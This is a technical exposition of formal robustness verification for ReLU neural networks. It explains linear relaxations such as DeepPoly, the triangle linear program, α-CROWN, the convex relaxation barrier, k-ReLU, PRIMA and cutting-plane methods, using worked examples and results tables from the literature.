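*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) states that DeepPoly is more precise than octagons, zones and zonotopes on neural networks, but the example network is an exception. Octagons cannot store x3 = x1 + x2, which involves three variables, but they can store its consequence x3 − x2 ≤ 1. Applying the ReLU gives x5 − x2 ≤ 1, because x2 + 1 is never negative. Similarly, octagons can store x6 + x2 ≤ 1. Adding these two inequalities gives x5 + x6 ≤ 2, so octagons with the most precise rule for each operation find the true maximum of x7, while DeepPoly's bound is 3. Zones cannot store x6 + x2 ≤ 1, because it bounds a sum, and their bound is 4.

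Octagons do well here because every weight is 1 or −1 and each neuron has only two inputs. A typical neuron adds up hundreds of inputs with irregular weights. Octagon constraints, which relate pairs of variables with coefficients of ±1, retain very little of such a sum, whereas DeepPoly stores it exactly.

A verifier that limits the number of bounds can still choose among several candidates. PROVER, a verifier by Ryou and colleagues, does this for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech. These networks multiply the outputs of curved activation functions, so no simple formula gives the best linear bound. PROVER computes five candidate lower bounds and five candidate upper bounds for each product. Keeping all of them would give 5^w combinations for a sum of w products. PROVER instead takes a weighted average of each set of five, which is also a sound bound, and adjusts the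 weights to suit the query. In a small example, this raised the lower bound on the difference between two class scores from −0.11 to 0.01, which was enough for a proof. For a ReLU, a weighted average of the two lower bounds gives the line λx.

### Four kinds of explosion

Papers on verification use "explosion" or "exponential blowup" for several different things:

- Derived constraints: the number of linear bounds after a verifier removes intermediate neurons, as in the argument by Singh and colleagues.
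- Corners: the number of corners of a polyhedron, which can be exponential even if it has few faces.
- On/off patterns: the number of ways in which the unstable neurons can be on or off.
- Reachable states: the number of configurations a system can be in. This is the usual meaning of "state space explosion" in model checking, a method that explores every state a program or circuit can reach. For example, ten components with ten states each can have 10^10 joint states.

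"State space explosion" is a poor name for DeepPoly's problem. A feedforward network computes its output in a single pass, so it has no sequence of states to explore, and DeepPoly doesn't enumerate states anyway.

Small networks with k unstable neurons show how the other three numbers can differ. In the first, each of k inputs ranges over [−1, 1] and feeds its own ReLU, and the output s is the sum of the ReLU outputs. The triangle relaxation needs 3k inequalities. Eliminating the variables for the ReLU outputs gives 2^k lower bounds on s, one for each subset of the inputs. The input box has 2^k corners, and all 2^k on/off patterns occur. Because the three numbers are equal in this network, it is easy to mistake one kind of exponential growth for another.

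Changing every output weight from 1 to −1 separates them. Each ReLU output now enters s with a negative weight, so s has only one lower bound. The number of corners and the number of patterns stay the same. (The upper bounds on s now number 2^k instead.)

The third network has one input x in [−1, 1] and k ReLUs that switch on at different values of x inside this range. The output s is again their sum. Combining the lower bounds in every way still gives 2^k bounds on s. But the neurons switch on one after another as x increases, so only k + 1 on/off patterns occur. Each lower bound is the largest only where its pattern occurs, so only k + 1 of the 2^k bounds are necessary. The input interval's only corners are its two ends.

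The table gives the numbers for k = 20:

| Network | Lower bounds on s | Necessary lower bounds | Corners of the input region | On/off patterns that occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 inputs, weights of 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 inputs, weights of −1 | 1 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 input, weights of 1 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 2 | 21 |

Even the first network is easy to verify for many queries. To prove that s is never negative, a verifier needs only the bound s ≥ 0, which interval propagation provides. Describing exactly how s depends on the inputs requires the million lower bounds, but a single query rarely needs that description. A linear program over the 60 triangle inequalities finds the minimum of s without writing out any of the derived bounds.

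## The best bound the triangle allows, and where it stops

A verifier can avoid the constraint explosion by keeping every neuron as a variable and giving the triangle inequalities to a linear programming solver, which finds the best bound they imply. A method with one lower line per neuron can reach the same bound if its slopes are well chosen, and it is usually much faster. Neither method can improve on this bound, which is often far from the exact answer.

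### The linear program

Suppose the query asks how small a class margin can be. The program minimises the margin, written as a linear expression in the variables, subject to these constraints:

- for each input, its interval
- for each weighted sum, the equation that defines the pre-activation x
- for each stable ReLU, y = 0 or y = x
- for each unstable ReLU, y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

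The numbers l and u are constants that the verifier has computed beforehand.

The program uses both lower bounds without choosing between them. DeepPoly cannot prove the query "x7 is never less than x1", but the program can. The solver looks for a single point that minimizes x5 + x6 − x1. At that point, x5 is at least 0 and at least x1 + x2, so it is at least their average, (x1 + x2)/2. Similarly, x6 is at least (x1 − x2)/2. The sum x5 + x6 is therefore at least x1, and the solver finds the exact minimum, 0, without writing out the four lower bounds on x7.

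The method can still be slow even though the program has polynomial size, because each program bounds only one expression. If the verifier tightens every neuron's interval, as Ehlers proposed, it must solve two programs per neuron, one for the lower end and one for the upper. Verifying a single image on the MNIST network with 1,810 hidden neurons from the DeepPoly experiments would take 3,620 programs, plus nine more to compare the correct digit with the others. Programs for the same layer can run in parallel, but the layers must be processed in order because each layer's triangles depend on the earlier intervals.

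Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but Ehlers notes that the simplex algorithm, which can take exponential time in the worst case, is often faster in practice than the algorithms with a polynomial guarantee. Linear programming solvers also make poor use of graphics processors, which is the main complaint in *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020).

### A different slope for every query

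The second approach keeps back-substitution and its single lower line y ≥ λx, but the verifier chooses λ between 0 and 1 for each neuron and each query. DeepPoly and CROWN instead fix λ with a rule that depends only on l and u.

For x7 − x1, let λ5 and λ6 be the slopes for x5 and x6. Back-substitution gives:

x7 − x1 ≥ λ5(x1 + x2) + λ6(x1 − x2) − x1 = (λ5 + λ6 − 1)·x1 + (λ5 − λ6)·x2

Over the input square, the smallest value of the right-hand side is −|λ5 + λ6 − 1| − |λ5 − λ6|. This is largest when both absolute values are 0, so the best choice is λ5 = λ6 = 1/2, which gives a lower bound of 0. The table repeats the calculation for other expressions:

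| Expression | Best λ5 | Best λ6 | Best lower bound | DeepPoly's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x7 − x1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| x7 − 2·x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| x7 − (x1 + x2)/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

All four bounds are exact. In the last row, the two neurons need different slopes even though their intervals are identical, so no rule based on l and u alone could produce those slopes.

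### Why the best slopes match the linear program

The best slopes and the linear program both give 0 for x7 − x1 because of duality. The argument is short for a network with one hidden layer.

Hold the inputs fixed for a moment. To minimise a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, the linear program sets each output with a negative weight to its upper line and each output with a positive weight to its lowest permitted value, max(0, x). This value is also the largest that λx can take for λ between 0 and 1, since λ = 1 is best when x is positive and λ = 0 when x is negative. Let g be the expression that back-substitution produces, which depends on the inputs and the slopes. The value of the linear program is then:

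- min over inputs of (max over slopes of g)

Back-substitution has to fix the slopes first and then considers the worst input. With the best slopes it gives:

- max over slopes of (min over inputs of g)

The second number can't be larger than the first, because slopes chosen for one input are at least as good there as slopes that must work for all inputs. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that the two numbers are equal. It applies because g is linear in the inputs when the slopes are fixed and linear in the slopes when the inputs are fixed, and the inputs and the slopes each range over a box.

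For a deeper network, the argument starts at the last layer of ReLUs and treats the earlier variables as inputs. Fixing the slopes of that layer leaves a smaller linear program over the earlier layers, so the same step works again.

In the dual of the linear program, the weights on the two lower bounds determine the slopes. A dual solution gives every inequality a nonnegative weight and adds the weighted inequalities to obtain a bound. If y ≥ 0 has weight p and y ≥ x has weight q, they add up to (p + q)·y ≥ q·x. Dividing by p + q gives y ≥ λx with λ = q/(p + q). Any mixture of the two lower bounds is therefore a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Salman and colleagues use this to show that Wong and Kolter's dual algorithm becomes Fast-Lin with one choice of slopes and CROWN with another.

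The equality holds if both methods use the same l and u for every neuron and the constraints on the earlier layers already imply that x lies between l and u. The second condition matters because the triangle's inequalities restrict x to [l, u], and back-substitution does not use this restriction.

The difference appears if we add a ReLU with pre-activation x7 − 1 and output y to the example, and suppose that a more exact method has supplied the true bound x7 ≤ 2. The pre-activation then has the interval [−1, 1], and the ReLU's upper line is y ≤ x7/2. In the linear program, y ≥ x7 − 1 and y ≤ x7/2 together imply x7 ≤ 2, so y is at most 1. Back-substitution to the inputs gives y ≤ x7/2 ≤ x1/2 + 1, which can be as high as 1.5, and no choice of slopes lowers this bound.

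Intervals from interval arithmetic or from back-substitution through the same triangles meet the second condition. This condition can fail when a verifier assumes that an unstable neuron is on or off. Xu and colleagues point out that the linear program and the best slopes can then give different results.

### α-CROWN

A large network has thousands of slopes, so a verifier needs an automatic way to choose them. Xu and colleagues use the same technique that trains neural networks, gradient descent. Researchers now call the method α-CROWN, after the Greek letter that the paper uses for λ. It works as follows:

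1. Set every slope with a quick rule such as CROWN's.
2. Compute the bound by back-substitution.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the bound changes with each slope.
4. Move every slope a small step in the direction that tightens the bound, and reset any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearer end.
5. Return to step 2, or stop.

Every set of slopes gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop after any round and keep the best result. (The paper's formula for the lower bound prints a minimum over the slopes where it should have a maximum. Taken literally, it would select the loosest bound.)

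With both slopes starting at 0, the bound on x7 − x1 is −1. Raising both slopes by 0.3 improves it to −0.4. Raising them by 0.3 again takes them to 0.6, slightly past their best value of 1/2, and gives a bound of −0.2. Smaller steps then bring the bound close to 0.

If l and u are fixed and the conditions above hold, α-CROWN can match the linear program but not beat it, and it may fall short because gradient descent may not reach the best slopes. It is faster than the linear program because each round uses the same kind of matrix products as running or training a network. Xu and colleagues report a speedup of one to two orders of magnitude on a graphics processor.

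### Beating a linear program with fixed intervals

In practice α-CROWN often gives tighter bounds than a linear program, because it does not have to keep l and u fixed. A verifier also computes the intervals of later neurons by back-substitution, so these intervals depend on the slopes of earlier neurons. Better slopes can shrink the intervals and therefore the triangles. A linear program can't adjust l and u, because the triangle's upper line, u(x − l)/(u − l), would no longer give a linear constraint if l and u were variables.

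The example network shows how much this can matter. CROWN's rule for ties sets λ5 = λ6 = 1, which gives x7 the interval [−2, 3] and makes the ReLU after it count as unstable. Suppose the query asks how far x9 can exceed x7. The true answer is 0, because x9 = x7. With the interval [−2, 3], the upper line is x9 ≤ 3(x7 + 2)/5, so:

x9 − x7 ≤ 1.2 − 0.4·x7

Back-substitution with λ5 = λ6 = 1 only knows that x7 is at least −2, which gives an upper bound of 2. The linear program has both lower bounds on x5 and x6 and can tell that x7 is at least 0, so its bound is 1.2. The table shows what happens as the two slopes decrease together:

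| λ5 and λ6 | Interval for x7 | Bound by back-substitution | Linear program with that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, 3] | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1/2 | [−1, 3] | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | [0, 3] (stable) | 0 | 0 |

At λ5 = λ6 = 1/2, back-substitution already gives a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the original interval. Xu and colleagues plot the same pattern for a real verification query. The first linear program, built from unoptimised intervals, gave a much tighter bound than back-substitution with the starting slopes. As the gradient method improved the slopes, back-substitution soon gave a tighter bound than that program. A new linear program built from the optimised intervals was then only slightly tighter than back-substitution.

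A linear program gives the weaker bound in this comparison only if its intervals are loose. In the example, minimising x7 with one extra linear program would give 0, which shows that the neuron is stable. When linear programs compute every interval, layer by layer, no choice of slopes in back-substitution can give a tighter bound. This follows by induction: smaller intervals give smaller triangles, so each interval from the linear programs is contained in the corresponding one from back-substitution. α-CROWN is attractive because it gets much of the benefit of tighter intervals without solving two linear programs per neuron.

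### The convex relaxation barrier

Around 2018, researchers proposed many verifiers that looked quite different. Some propagated linear bounds forwards or backwards, and others solved dual problems. Salman and colleagues put them in one framework and proved that none of them can give a tighter bound than the linear program with the best possible triangles. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

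Two theorems support the claim. Theorem 4.1 shows that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same value under mild conditions that ReLU networks satisfy, so a verifier that works on the dual may be faster, but its bound can't be tighter.

Dvijotham and colleagues skip the triangle and take the dual of the original problem with the exact ReLU in it. This dual allows a candidate solution to violate the equation y = ReLU(x), but adds a penalty proportional to the violation. Theorem 4.2 shows that the best bound from this dual is again the one from the triangles, even though the dual keeps the exact function.

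This is because the penalties are linear. Once the dual variables are fixed, the problem splits by neuron, and each part minimises a linear expression over the graph of the ReLU on [l, u]. A linear expression has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, and the convex hull of this graph is the triangle. The dual therefore gives the same bound for the exact ReLU as for its triangle relaxation.

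The theorems also hold for other common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh, each with its own convex hull in place of the triangle. The framework does not cover exact verifiers, as well as relaxations that link several neurons or treat a ReLU together with its weighted sum.

For x7, the barrier is 3, because the triangles allow x5 = x6 = 1.5 at the input (1, 0), where both true values are 1. A proof that uses only the linear program's constraints can't exclude this point, so it can't give an upper bound below 3. Better slopes for the lower lines don't help, because an upper bound on x7 uses only the upper lines. The intervals can't be tightened either, because [−2, 2] is already the exact range of x3 and x4.

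The false point arises because each triangle contains averages of points on the ReLU graph. The pair x3 = 1, x5 = 1.5 is the average of the points (2, 2) and (−2, 0) with weights 3/4 and 1/4, and the same is true of x4 and x6. Each of these points is a correct input-output pair for its neuron. But x3 is 2 only at the input (1, 1), while x4 is 2 only at (1, −1). The two averages therefore use different network inputs, and no constraint in the program requires those inputs to match.

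Salman and colleagues name this loss of relations within a layer as one source of looseness, along with the growth of errors from layer to layer and the error that every unstable neuron adds.

### An experiment of 22 CPU-years

Salman and colleagues measured how far the barrier is from the exact answer on real networks, which the theorems don't establish. They solved the linear programs for every neuron of a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1000 processors.

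They compared three versions of the method. The first, which needs the least computation, was Wong and Kolter's dual algorithm, which sets its slopes by a rule. The second used this algorithm for the intervals but solved an exact linear program for the final margin. The third solved linear programs throughout and therefore reached the barrier. For comparison, they also ran a strong gradient-based attack and, on smaller MNIST networks, an exact solver with a limit of one hour per problem.

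The table gives the error under attack, as a percentage of test images, for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack gives a lower bound on this error because it counts only images for which it found a violation. The two relaxations give upper bounds. The table gives a range where the exact solver ran out of time on some images.

| Training and perturbation | Attack | Exact solver | Best relaxation | Cheap dual algorithm |
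|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On attacked images, 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| On the dual bound, 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| On the dual bound, 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

Salman and colleagues conclude that the best relaxation does not improve enough on the faster one to close the gap. This is a fair summary for networks trained normally or on attacked images. In the first row, the true error is at most 13.48%, but the best relaxation proves only that it is at most 26.41%. The improvement is still not negligible, since the faster algorithm's bound in that row is between 21.6 and 25 points too high and the linear programs remove 8.7 of those points.

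In a second experiment, they looked for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. The attack gives an upper bound on its size, and the relaxations give lower bounds, found by binary search. On MNIST, the upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bound for networks with ordinary training or training on attacked images, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the dual bound. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the lower bound for all networks. These ratios are rough because the linear programs were so slow that the experiment covered only ten images from each dataset.

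### How much of the gap belongs to the attack

These factors compare the relaxation with an attack, which may miss the smallest harmful perturbation. Part of each gap may therefore come from the attack, as a preliminary paper by Tang (2022), *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, implies.

For some networks, the exact solver gives the true error, which shows how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the relaxation. For the network trained on the dual bound at a perturbation of 0.3, the bounds from the attack and the best relaxation are 2.88 points apart. The attack's bound is 2.56 points below the true error, and the relaxation's is 0.32 points above it. At 0.1, the relaxation accounts for more of the gap, with its bound 2.79 points above the true error and the attack's 1.06 points below.

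For ordinary training at 0.02, the relaxation accounts for at least 12.93 of the 16.35 points. Weng and colleagues also found the relaxation to be loose in a comparison that used a much smaller network and no attack. The exact distortion was about 2.4 times what linear programs could guarantee.

The barrier therefore matters for networks trained without regard to the verifier, but it almost disappears for some networks trained to be easy to verify. Tang also concludes from a theoretical analysis of linear bounds that their tightness depends heavily on the trained weights. Salman and colleagues note that the barrier need not be a problem for certified training, citing the results with interval bounds as an example.

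### Functions of one input

Since the error depends on the weights, a designer could look for another network that computes the same function but has exact triangle bounds. Baader and colleagues studied when such a network exists. They call an analysis precise if it gives the exact minimum and maximum of the network's output on every box of inputs.

ReLU networks compute continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces. For functions of this kind with a single input, the paper's results are:

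| Relaxation | Functions that never decrease or never increase | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with λ always 0, or always 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle relaxation | yes | yes | open |

The triangle gives exact bounds for convex functions of one input because a network can express them as a linear term plus ReLUs with positive weights. The upper line of every unstable ReLU touches its graph at both ends of the input interval, so the sum of the lines meets the function at both ends. Since a convex function reaches its maximum at one of the ends, the upper bound is exact. The lower bound is exact because the lower edge of each triangle is the ReLU itself.

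The second lower bound matters even here. Each ReLU can switch on to the right or left of its bend, so a function with k bends has 2^k encodings of this form. The triangle is exact for all of them, but DeepPoly with λ = 0 is exact for only one. For example, a network can compute ReLU(x) as x + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], the triangle gives the correct minimum of 0. DeepPoly with λ = 0 bounds ReLU(−x) below by 0, so its lower bound on the output is x, which can be as low as −1.

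### The maximum of two inputs

With two inputs, the argument for the upper bound fails, because the upper lines may touch their ReLUs at different corners of the input box, as those of x5 and x6 do. The simplest function affected is the maximum of two numbers p and q. It increases with both inputs, so its largest value on a box is at the upper corner, and running the network once is enough to find it. Yet, as mentioned earlier, no finite ReLU network for it has exact triangle bounds on every box. In outline, the proof by Baader and colleagues runs:

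1. Assume that some network computes the maximum with exact triangle bounds. Its finitely many ReLUs divide the plane into finitely many regions. There is therefore a point on the diagonal p = q with a small box around it in which every ReLU is either stable or switches exactly at p = q.
2. In this box, merge the unstable ReLUs. A sum of ReLUs that all switch at p = q equals a multiple of p − q plus a multiple of ReLU(p − q). Applying another ReLU that switches there gives an expression of the same form. None of these replacements makes the triangle bounds looser.
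3. Repeat this until one ReLU is left. The network now has the form b + v·p + w·q + α·ReLU(p − q). To compute the maximum, it must have b = 0, v = 0, w = 1 and α = 1, so it is q + ReLU(p − q).
4. On the unit square, the upper bound for this network is 1.5 instead of 1. After shifting and rescaling, the same error appears in the small box. The original network's bounds are at least as loose there, which contradicts the assumption.

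Adding more neurons or layers doesn't help, because close enough to the diagonal every such network reduces to the same single ReLU.

The theorem is about exact bounds and gives little information about the size of the error. On a square with side s, the bound for q + ReLU(p − q) is s/2 too high. For a large network, the square in the proof may be tiny, which would make the error tiny too. The 2019 theorem on interval bounds shows that a suitable network can approximate the maximum with interval bounds as close to exact as desired. Baader and colleagues note that the same follows for tighter relaxations such as the triangle.

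### A barrier for every convex relaxation

Mao and colleagues argue that the limit also applies to relaxations that consider several neurons together, so "single-neuron barrier" is a misnomer. In their example, two ReLUs map the input square to a set with two arms, one reaching the point (2, 0) and the other (0, 2). The later layers compute |a − 1| + |b − 1| for each point (a, b) of this set, and the smallest value is 1. But any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the value is 0. A relaxation that passes a convex set from one layer to the next must therefore allow 0, however many neurons it considers together. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

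Mao and colleagues prove that relaxing several layers jointly does not avoid this if the verifier can only handle a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, even 99%. Their proof separates the two halves of a network like the one above with extra layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. With enough of these, no group of layers that the verifier considers jointly contains both halves, so the midpoint reappears. They also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

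The error disappears if the verifier takes the convex hull of the whole network at once. Computing that hull gives the exact bounds, so in the worst case it is as hard as the original verification problem.

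## Constraints that link several neurons

In the example, x7 can reach 3 under the triangle constraints because they allow x3 and x4 to take any two values in [−2, 2]. But x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2 always lie in the diamond |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2. A multi-neuron relaxation uses relations like this one to constrain several neurons of a layer together, so its bounds can be tighter than those of the best single-neuron relaxation.

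### One joint constraint

For every number x, |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x. The inequality for the diamond therefore becomes a linear constraint on pre-activations and outputs:

2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2

Since x3 + x4 = 2·x1, this is the same as x5 + x6 ≤ x1 + 1. The upper lines of the two triangles only gave x5 + x6 ≤ x1 + 2. With the new constraint, the upper bound on x7 is 2, its true maximum, so a verifier can now prove that x7 stays below 3.

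Later bounds improve as well. Back-substitution gave x11 ≤ 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2, which is x5 + 0.5·(x5 + x6) + 2. Using the upper line for x5 and the joint constraint for the sum gives x11 ≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 + 3.5, which is at most 5. One extra constraint makes all the remaining loose upper bounds exact:

| Quantity | Upper bound from triangles | With the joint constraint | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
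| x7 and x9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| x11 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| x11 − x12 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The tighter relaxation needs five inequalities for x5 and x6 instead of six, because the joint constraint implies both upper lines. Averaging x6 ≥ 0 and x6 ≥ x4 gives x6 ≥ x4/2, and substituting this into the joint constraint gives x5 ≤ x3/2 + 1. Swapping the two neurons in this argument gives the upper line for x6.

### The gain comes from the inputs

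Considering two ReLUs together does not help by itself. If the verifier knows only that (x3, x4) lies in the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], the joint convex hull is the product of the two triangles, as explained earlier. The box contains (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and a weighted average of these two cases still gives the false point x5 = x6 = 1.5.

The precision comes from the diamond excluding both (2, 2) and (−2, −2). A multi-neuron relaxation therefore needs a joint description of the pre-activations and a convex hull over that description.

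### k-ReLU

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, developed this idea into a general method, k-ReLU. For one layer, it works as follows:

1. Divide the unstable neurons into groups of k. The method puts neurons with large triangles together, since they have the most precision to regain.
2. For each group, use a fast verifier such as DeepPoly to bound every sum of its pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. Leaving out the sum with only zeros gives 3^k − 1 constraints.
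3. Split the resulting shape into up to 2^k cases, according to which neurons of the group are on. Within each case, every output is either 0 or equal to its pre-activation.
4. Compute the convex hull of all the cases, in a space with k pre-activations and k outputs.
5. Add the inequalities that describe the hull to a linear program for the whole network.

For x3 and x4, step 2 gives eight constraints: four for the box and four for the diamond. Step 3 cuts the diamond into four triangles, one for each on/off pattern, and step 4 produces the joint constraint given above.

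Singh and colleagues demonstrate the method on almost the same network, but with x7 = x5 + 2·x6. DeepPoly's upper bound on this x7 is 5, and a linear program with both lower bounds of each triangle doesn't improve it. With k = 2, the bound falls to 4, the true maximum.

Computing the hull in step 4 takes the most time. A group of three neurons has up to 8 cases in 6 dimensions, and a group of five has up to 32 cases in 10 dimensions, with 242 input constraints. The worst-case time is exponential in k, so treating a whole layer as one group is infeasible. For groups of five, the verifier instead computes a hull for each of the ten subsets of three neurons and combines their constraints. This gives a looser result than the full hull but takes much less time.

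### What k-ReLU gained in 2019

The kPoly verifier combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly. Singh and colleagues compared it with DeepPoly alone and with RefineZono, which uses solvers to refine the results of DeepZ. They used the first 1000 test images of each dataset, except those a network misclassified. Each cell gives the number of images proved robust and then the average time per image in seconds. A network labelled "6 × 100" has six layers of 100 neurons.

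| Network and perturbation | Images | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100, 0.026 | 960 | 160 / 0.3 | 312 / 310 | 441 / 307 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200, 0.015 | 950 | 259 / 0.9 | 316 / 860 | 506 / 464 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.12 | 980 | 158 / 3 | 179 / 707 | 347 / 477 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 929 | 711 / 21 | 648 / 285 | 736 / 40 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 2/255 | 631 | 421 / 43 | 305 / 592 | 459 / 346 |
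| CIFAR-10, residual, 8/255 | 290 | 243 / 12 | 243 / 27 | 245 / 91 |

On the 9 × 200 network, kPoly verified almost twice as many images as DeepPoly but took about 500 times as long. The gains were much smaller on the networks in the last three rows, whose training had made them more robust. On the residual network, the largest with 107,496 neurons, kPoly verified only two more images than DeepPoly. It was also not faster than RefineZono there, contrary to the paper's statement that it is faster on all networks.

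Joint constraints don't account for all of kPoly's gain over DeepPoly. kPoly also solves linear programs, which DeepPoly doesn't, and on the fully connected networks it used an exact on/off encoding for one layer. A smaller experiment isolates the effect of joint constraints better. On the first 100 images for the small convolutional MNIST network, kPoly verified 20 with separate triangles and 35 with joint constraints. It still verified 34 when it grouped neurons at random, so the rule for choosing groups hardly mattered there.

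Singh and colleagues also measured the volume of the box of possible outputs for one image on the 9 × 200 network. It was about 4.5 × 10^14 with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. The ratios are so large because the box has ten dimensions, one per digit. Its sides are about eight times shorter on average with groups of three than with separate triangles.

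### PRIMA: approximating the hull

Exact hulls limit the size and number of the groups. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) uses approximate hulls instead. It still bounds the pre-activations of each group with 3^k − 1 constraints, but it differs from k-ReLU in two ways.

PRIMA's groups, typically of three to five neurons, may overlap. If x3 shares one group with x4 and another with a third neuron, the verifier can use both relations. Using every possible group would take too much computation, since a layer of 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 groups of three. PRIMA therefore divides the layer into smaller sets and, within each set, selects groups so that any two share at most a fixed number of neurons.

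PRIMA also avoids computing one large hull per group by splitting the input shape one neuron at a time, computing linear bounds on the outputs in each piece, and rejoining the pieces in stages. Much of the work therefore takes place in fewer dimensions. Each join uses an approximate hull algorithm that runs in polynomial time and is exact in low dimensions. The approximate hull always contains the true one, so the result is sound.

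These changes let PRIMA process up to 100 times as many groups as k-ReLU. Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, and up to 30% and 34% more on networks with the curved activation functions sigmoid and tanh. It was up to ten times faster than earlier verifiers based on tight convex relaxations. They also used it to verify an autonomous-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes. On some ReLU classifiers, however, PRIMA only matched the best existing verifiers.

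### A long list that is quick to search

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues obtained tighter bounds without grouping neurons, by bounding a single ReLU in terms of all the inputs to its weighted sum. A neuron with a hundred inputs can need about 5 × 10^30 upper bounds, but their algorithm quickly finds the tightest one at any point.

A change of variables shows why this is possible. For each input i, let t_i be its position in its interval, from 0 at the end that makes the pre-activation smallest to 1 at the end that makes it largest. Let c_i be the amount by which the pre-activation rises when t_i goes from 0 to 1. The pre-activation is then l + Σ c_i·t_i, and its upper bound is u = l + Σ c_i. For an unstable neuron with output y, consider all bounds of the form

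y ≤ Σ v_i·t_i, where each v_i lies between 0 and c_i and the v_i add up to u.

Every such bound is sound. The right-hand side is never negative, so the bound holds when the neuron is off. When the neuron is on, the pre-activation minus the right-hand side is l + Σ (c_i − v_i)·t_i, which is at most l + Σ c_i − u = 0.

The triangle's upper line distributes u in proportion to the c_i. To get the tightest bound at a particular point, a verifier should instead assign weight to the inputs in increasing order of t_i, giving each its limit c_i until too little remains to do so. The next input gets the remainder, and the others get nothing. The exponentially long list consists of the possible results of this allocation.

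For the neuron ReLU(p + q + r − 1.5) with three inputs in [0, 1], each t_i is the input itself, every c_i is 1, and u is 1.5. The list contains six bounds, such as y ≤ p + q/2 and y ≤ q + r/2. At p = 0.9, q = 0.2 and r = 0.4, the two smallest inputs are q and r, so the tightest bound is q + r/2 = 0.4. The triangle bound at the same point is 0.75, and the true output is 0.

Sorting the t_i takes time on the order of n·log n for n inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the search can also run in time on the order of n. A linear programming solver can therefore start with a short list of constraints, find a solution, add the inequalities it violates and solve again. The ellipsoid algorithm for linear programs needs only a fast routine that finds violated inequalities, so it can solve the whole relaxation in polynomial time if the weights and biases are rational.

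A verifier that writes out every derived inequality cannot avoid the constraint explosion, but a solver can work with an exponentially long list if it can quickly find inequalities that its current solution violates. For some tight relaxations, no polynomial-time search can do this unless P = NP. For example, the joint convex hull of a whole hidden layer and its inputs would give exact bounds for networks with one hidden layer, and verifying even those networks is coNP-hard.

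Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on their inequalities. OptC2V uses linear programs, while FastC2V uses back-substitution and adapts its upper bounds as it runs. In their experiments, FastC2V did better than a linear program that used the triangle bound for every neuron. Both verifiers were also competitive with kPoly and RefineZono, and in several cases they verified more images.

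### General cutting planes

Solvers for mixed-integer programs, which combine continuous and on/off variables, have long used cutting planes, or cuts, to tighten their relaxations. A cut is a linear inequality that holds for every actual solution but excludes some of the false points the relaxation allows. The joint constraint x5 + x6 ≤ x1 + 1 is an example.

In a ReLU network, a cut can involve pre-activations, outputs and the switches δ (1 for on, 0 for off). For example, if two neurons are never both on for the same input, δ + δ′ ≤ 1 is a valid cut. The variables can come from any layers, whereas k-ReLU and PRIMA link only neurons within one layer.

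Fast verifiers based on back-substitution could not use such general constraints until Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced GCP-CROWN in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022). They had noticed that leading verifiers sometimes timed out on queries that a mixed-integer solver, by using cuts, answered quickly and occasionally without splitting into cases at all.

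GCP-CROWN gives every cut a weight β ≥ 0 and adds the weighted cut to the expression it wants to bound. In the example, the cut can be written as x1 + 1 − x5 − x6 ≥ 0. Adding β times a quantity that is never negative can only raise an upper bound, so:

x7 ≤ x5 + x6 + β·(x1 + 1 − x5 − x6) = (1 − β)·(x5 + x6) + β·(x1 + 1)

For β between 0 and 1, back-substitution with the upper lines turns this into x1 + 2 − β, which is at most 3 − β. With β = 0 this is DeepPoly's bound of 3, and with β = 1 it is the exact maximum of 2. The verifier improves the weights β and the slopes of the lower lines together by gradient steps. Every permitted choice of weights and slopes gives a sound bound, and the verifier never has to solve a linear program.

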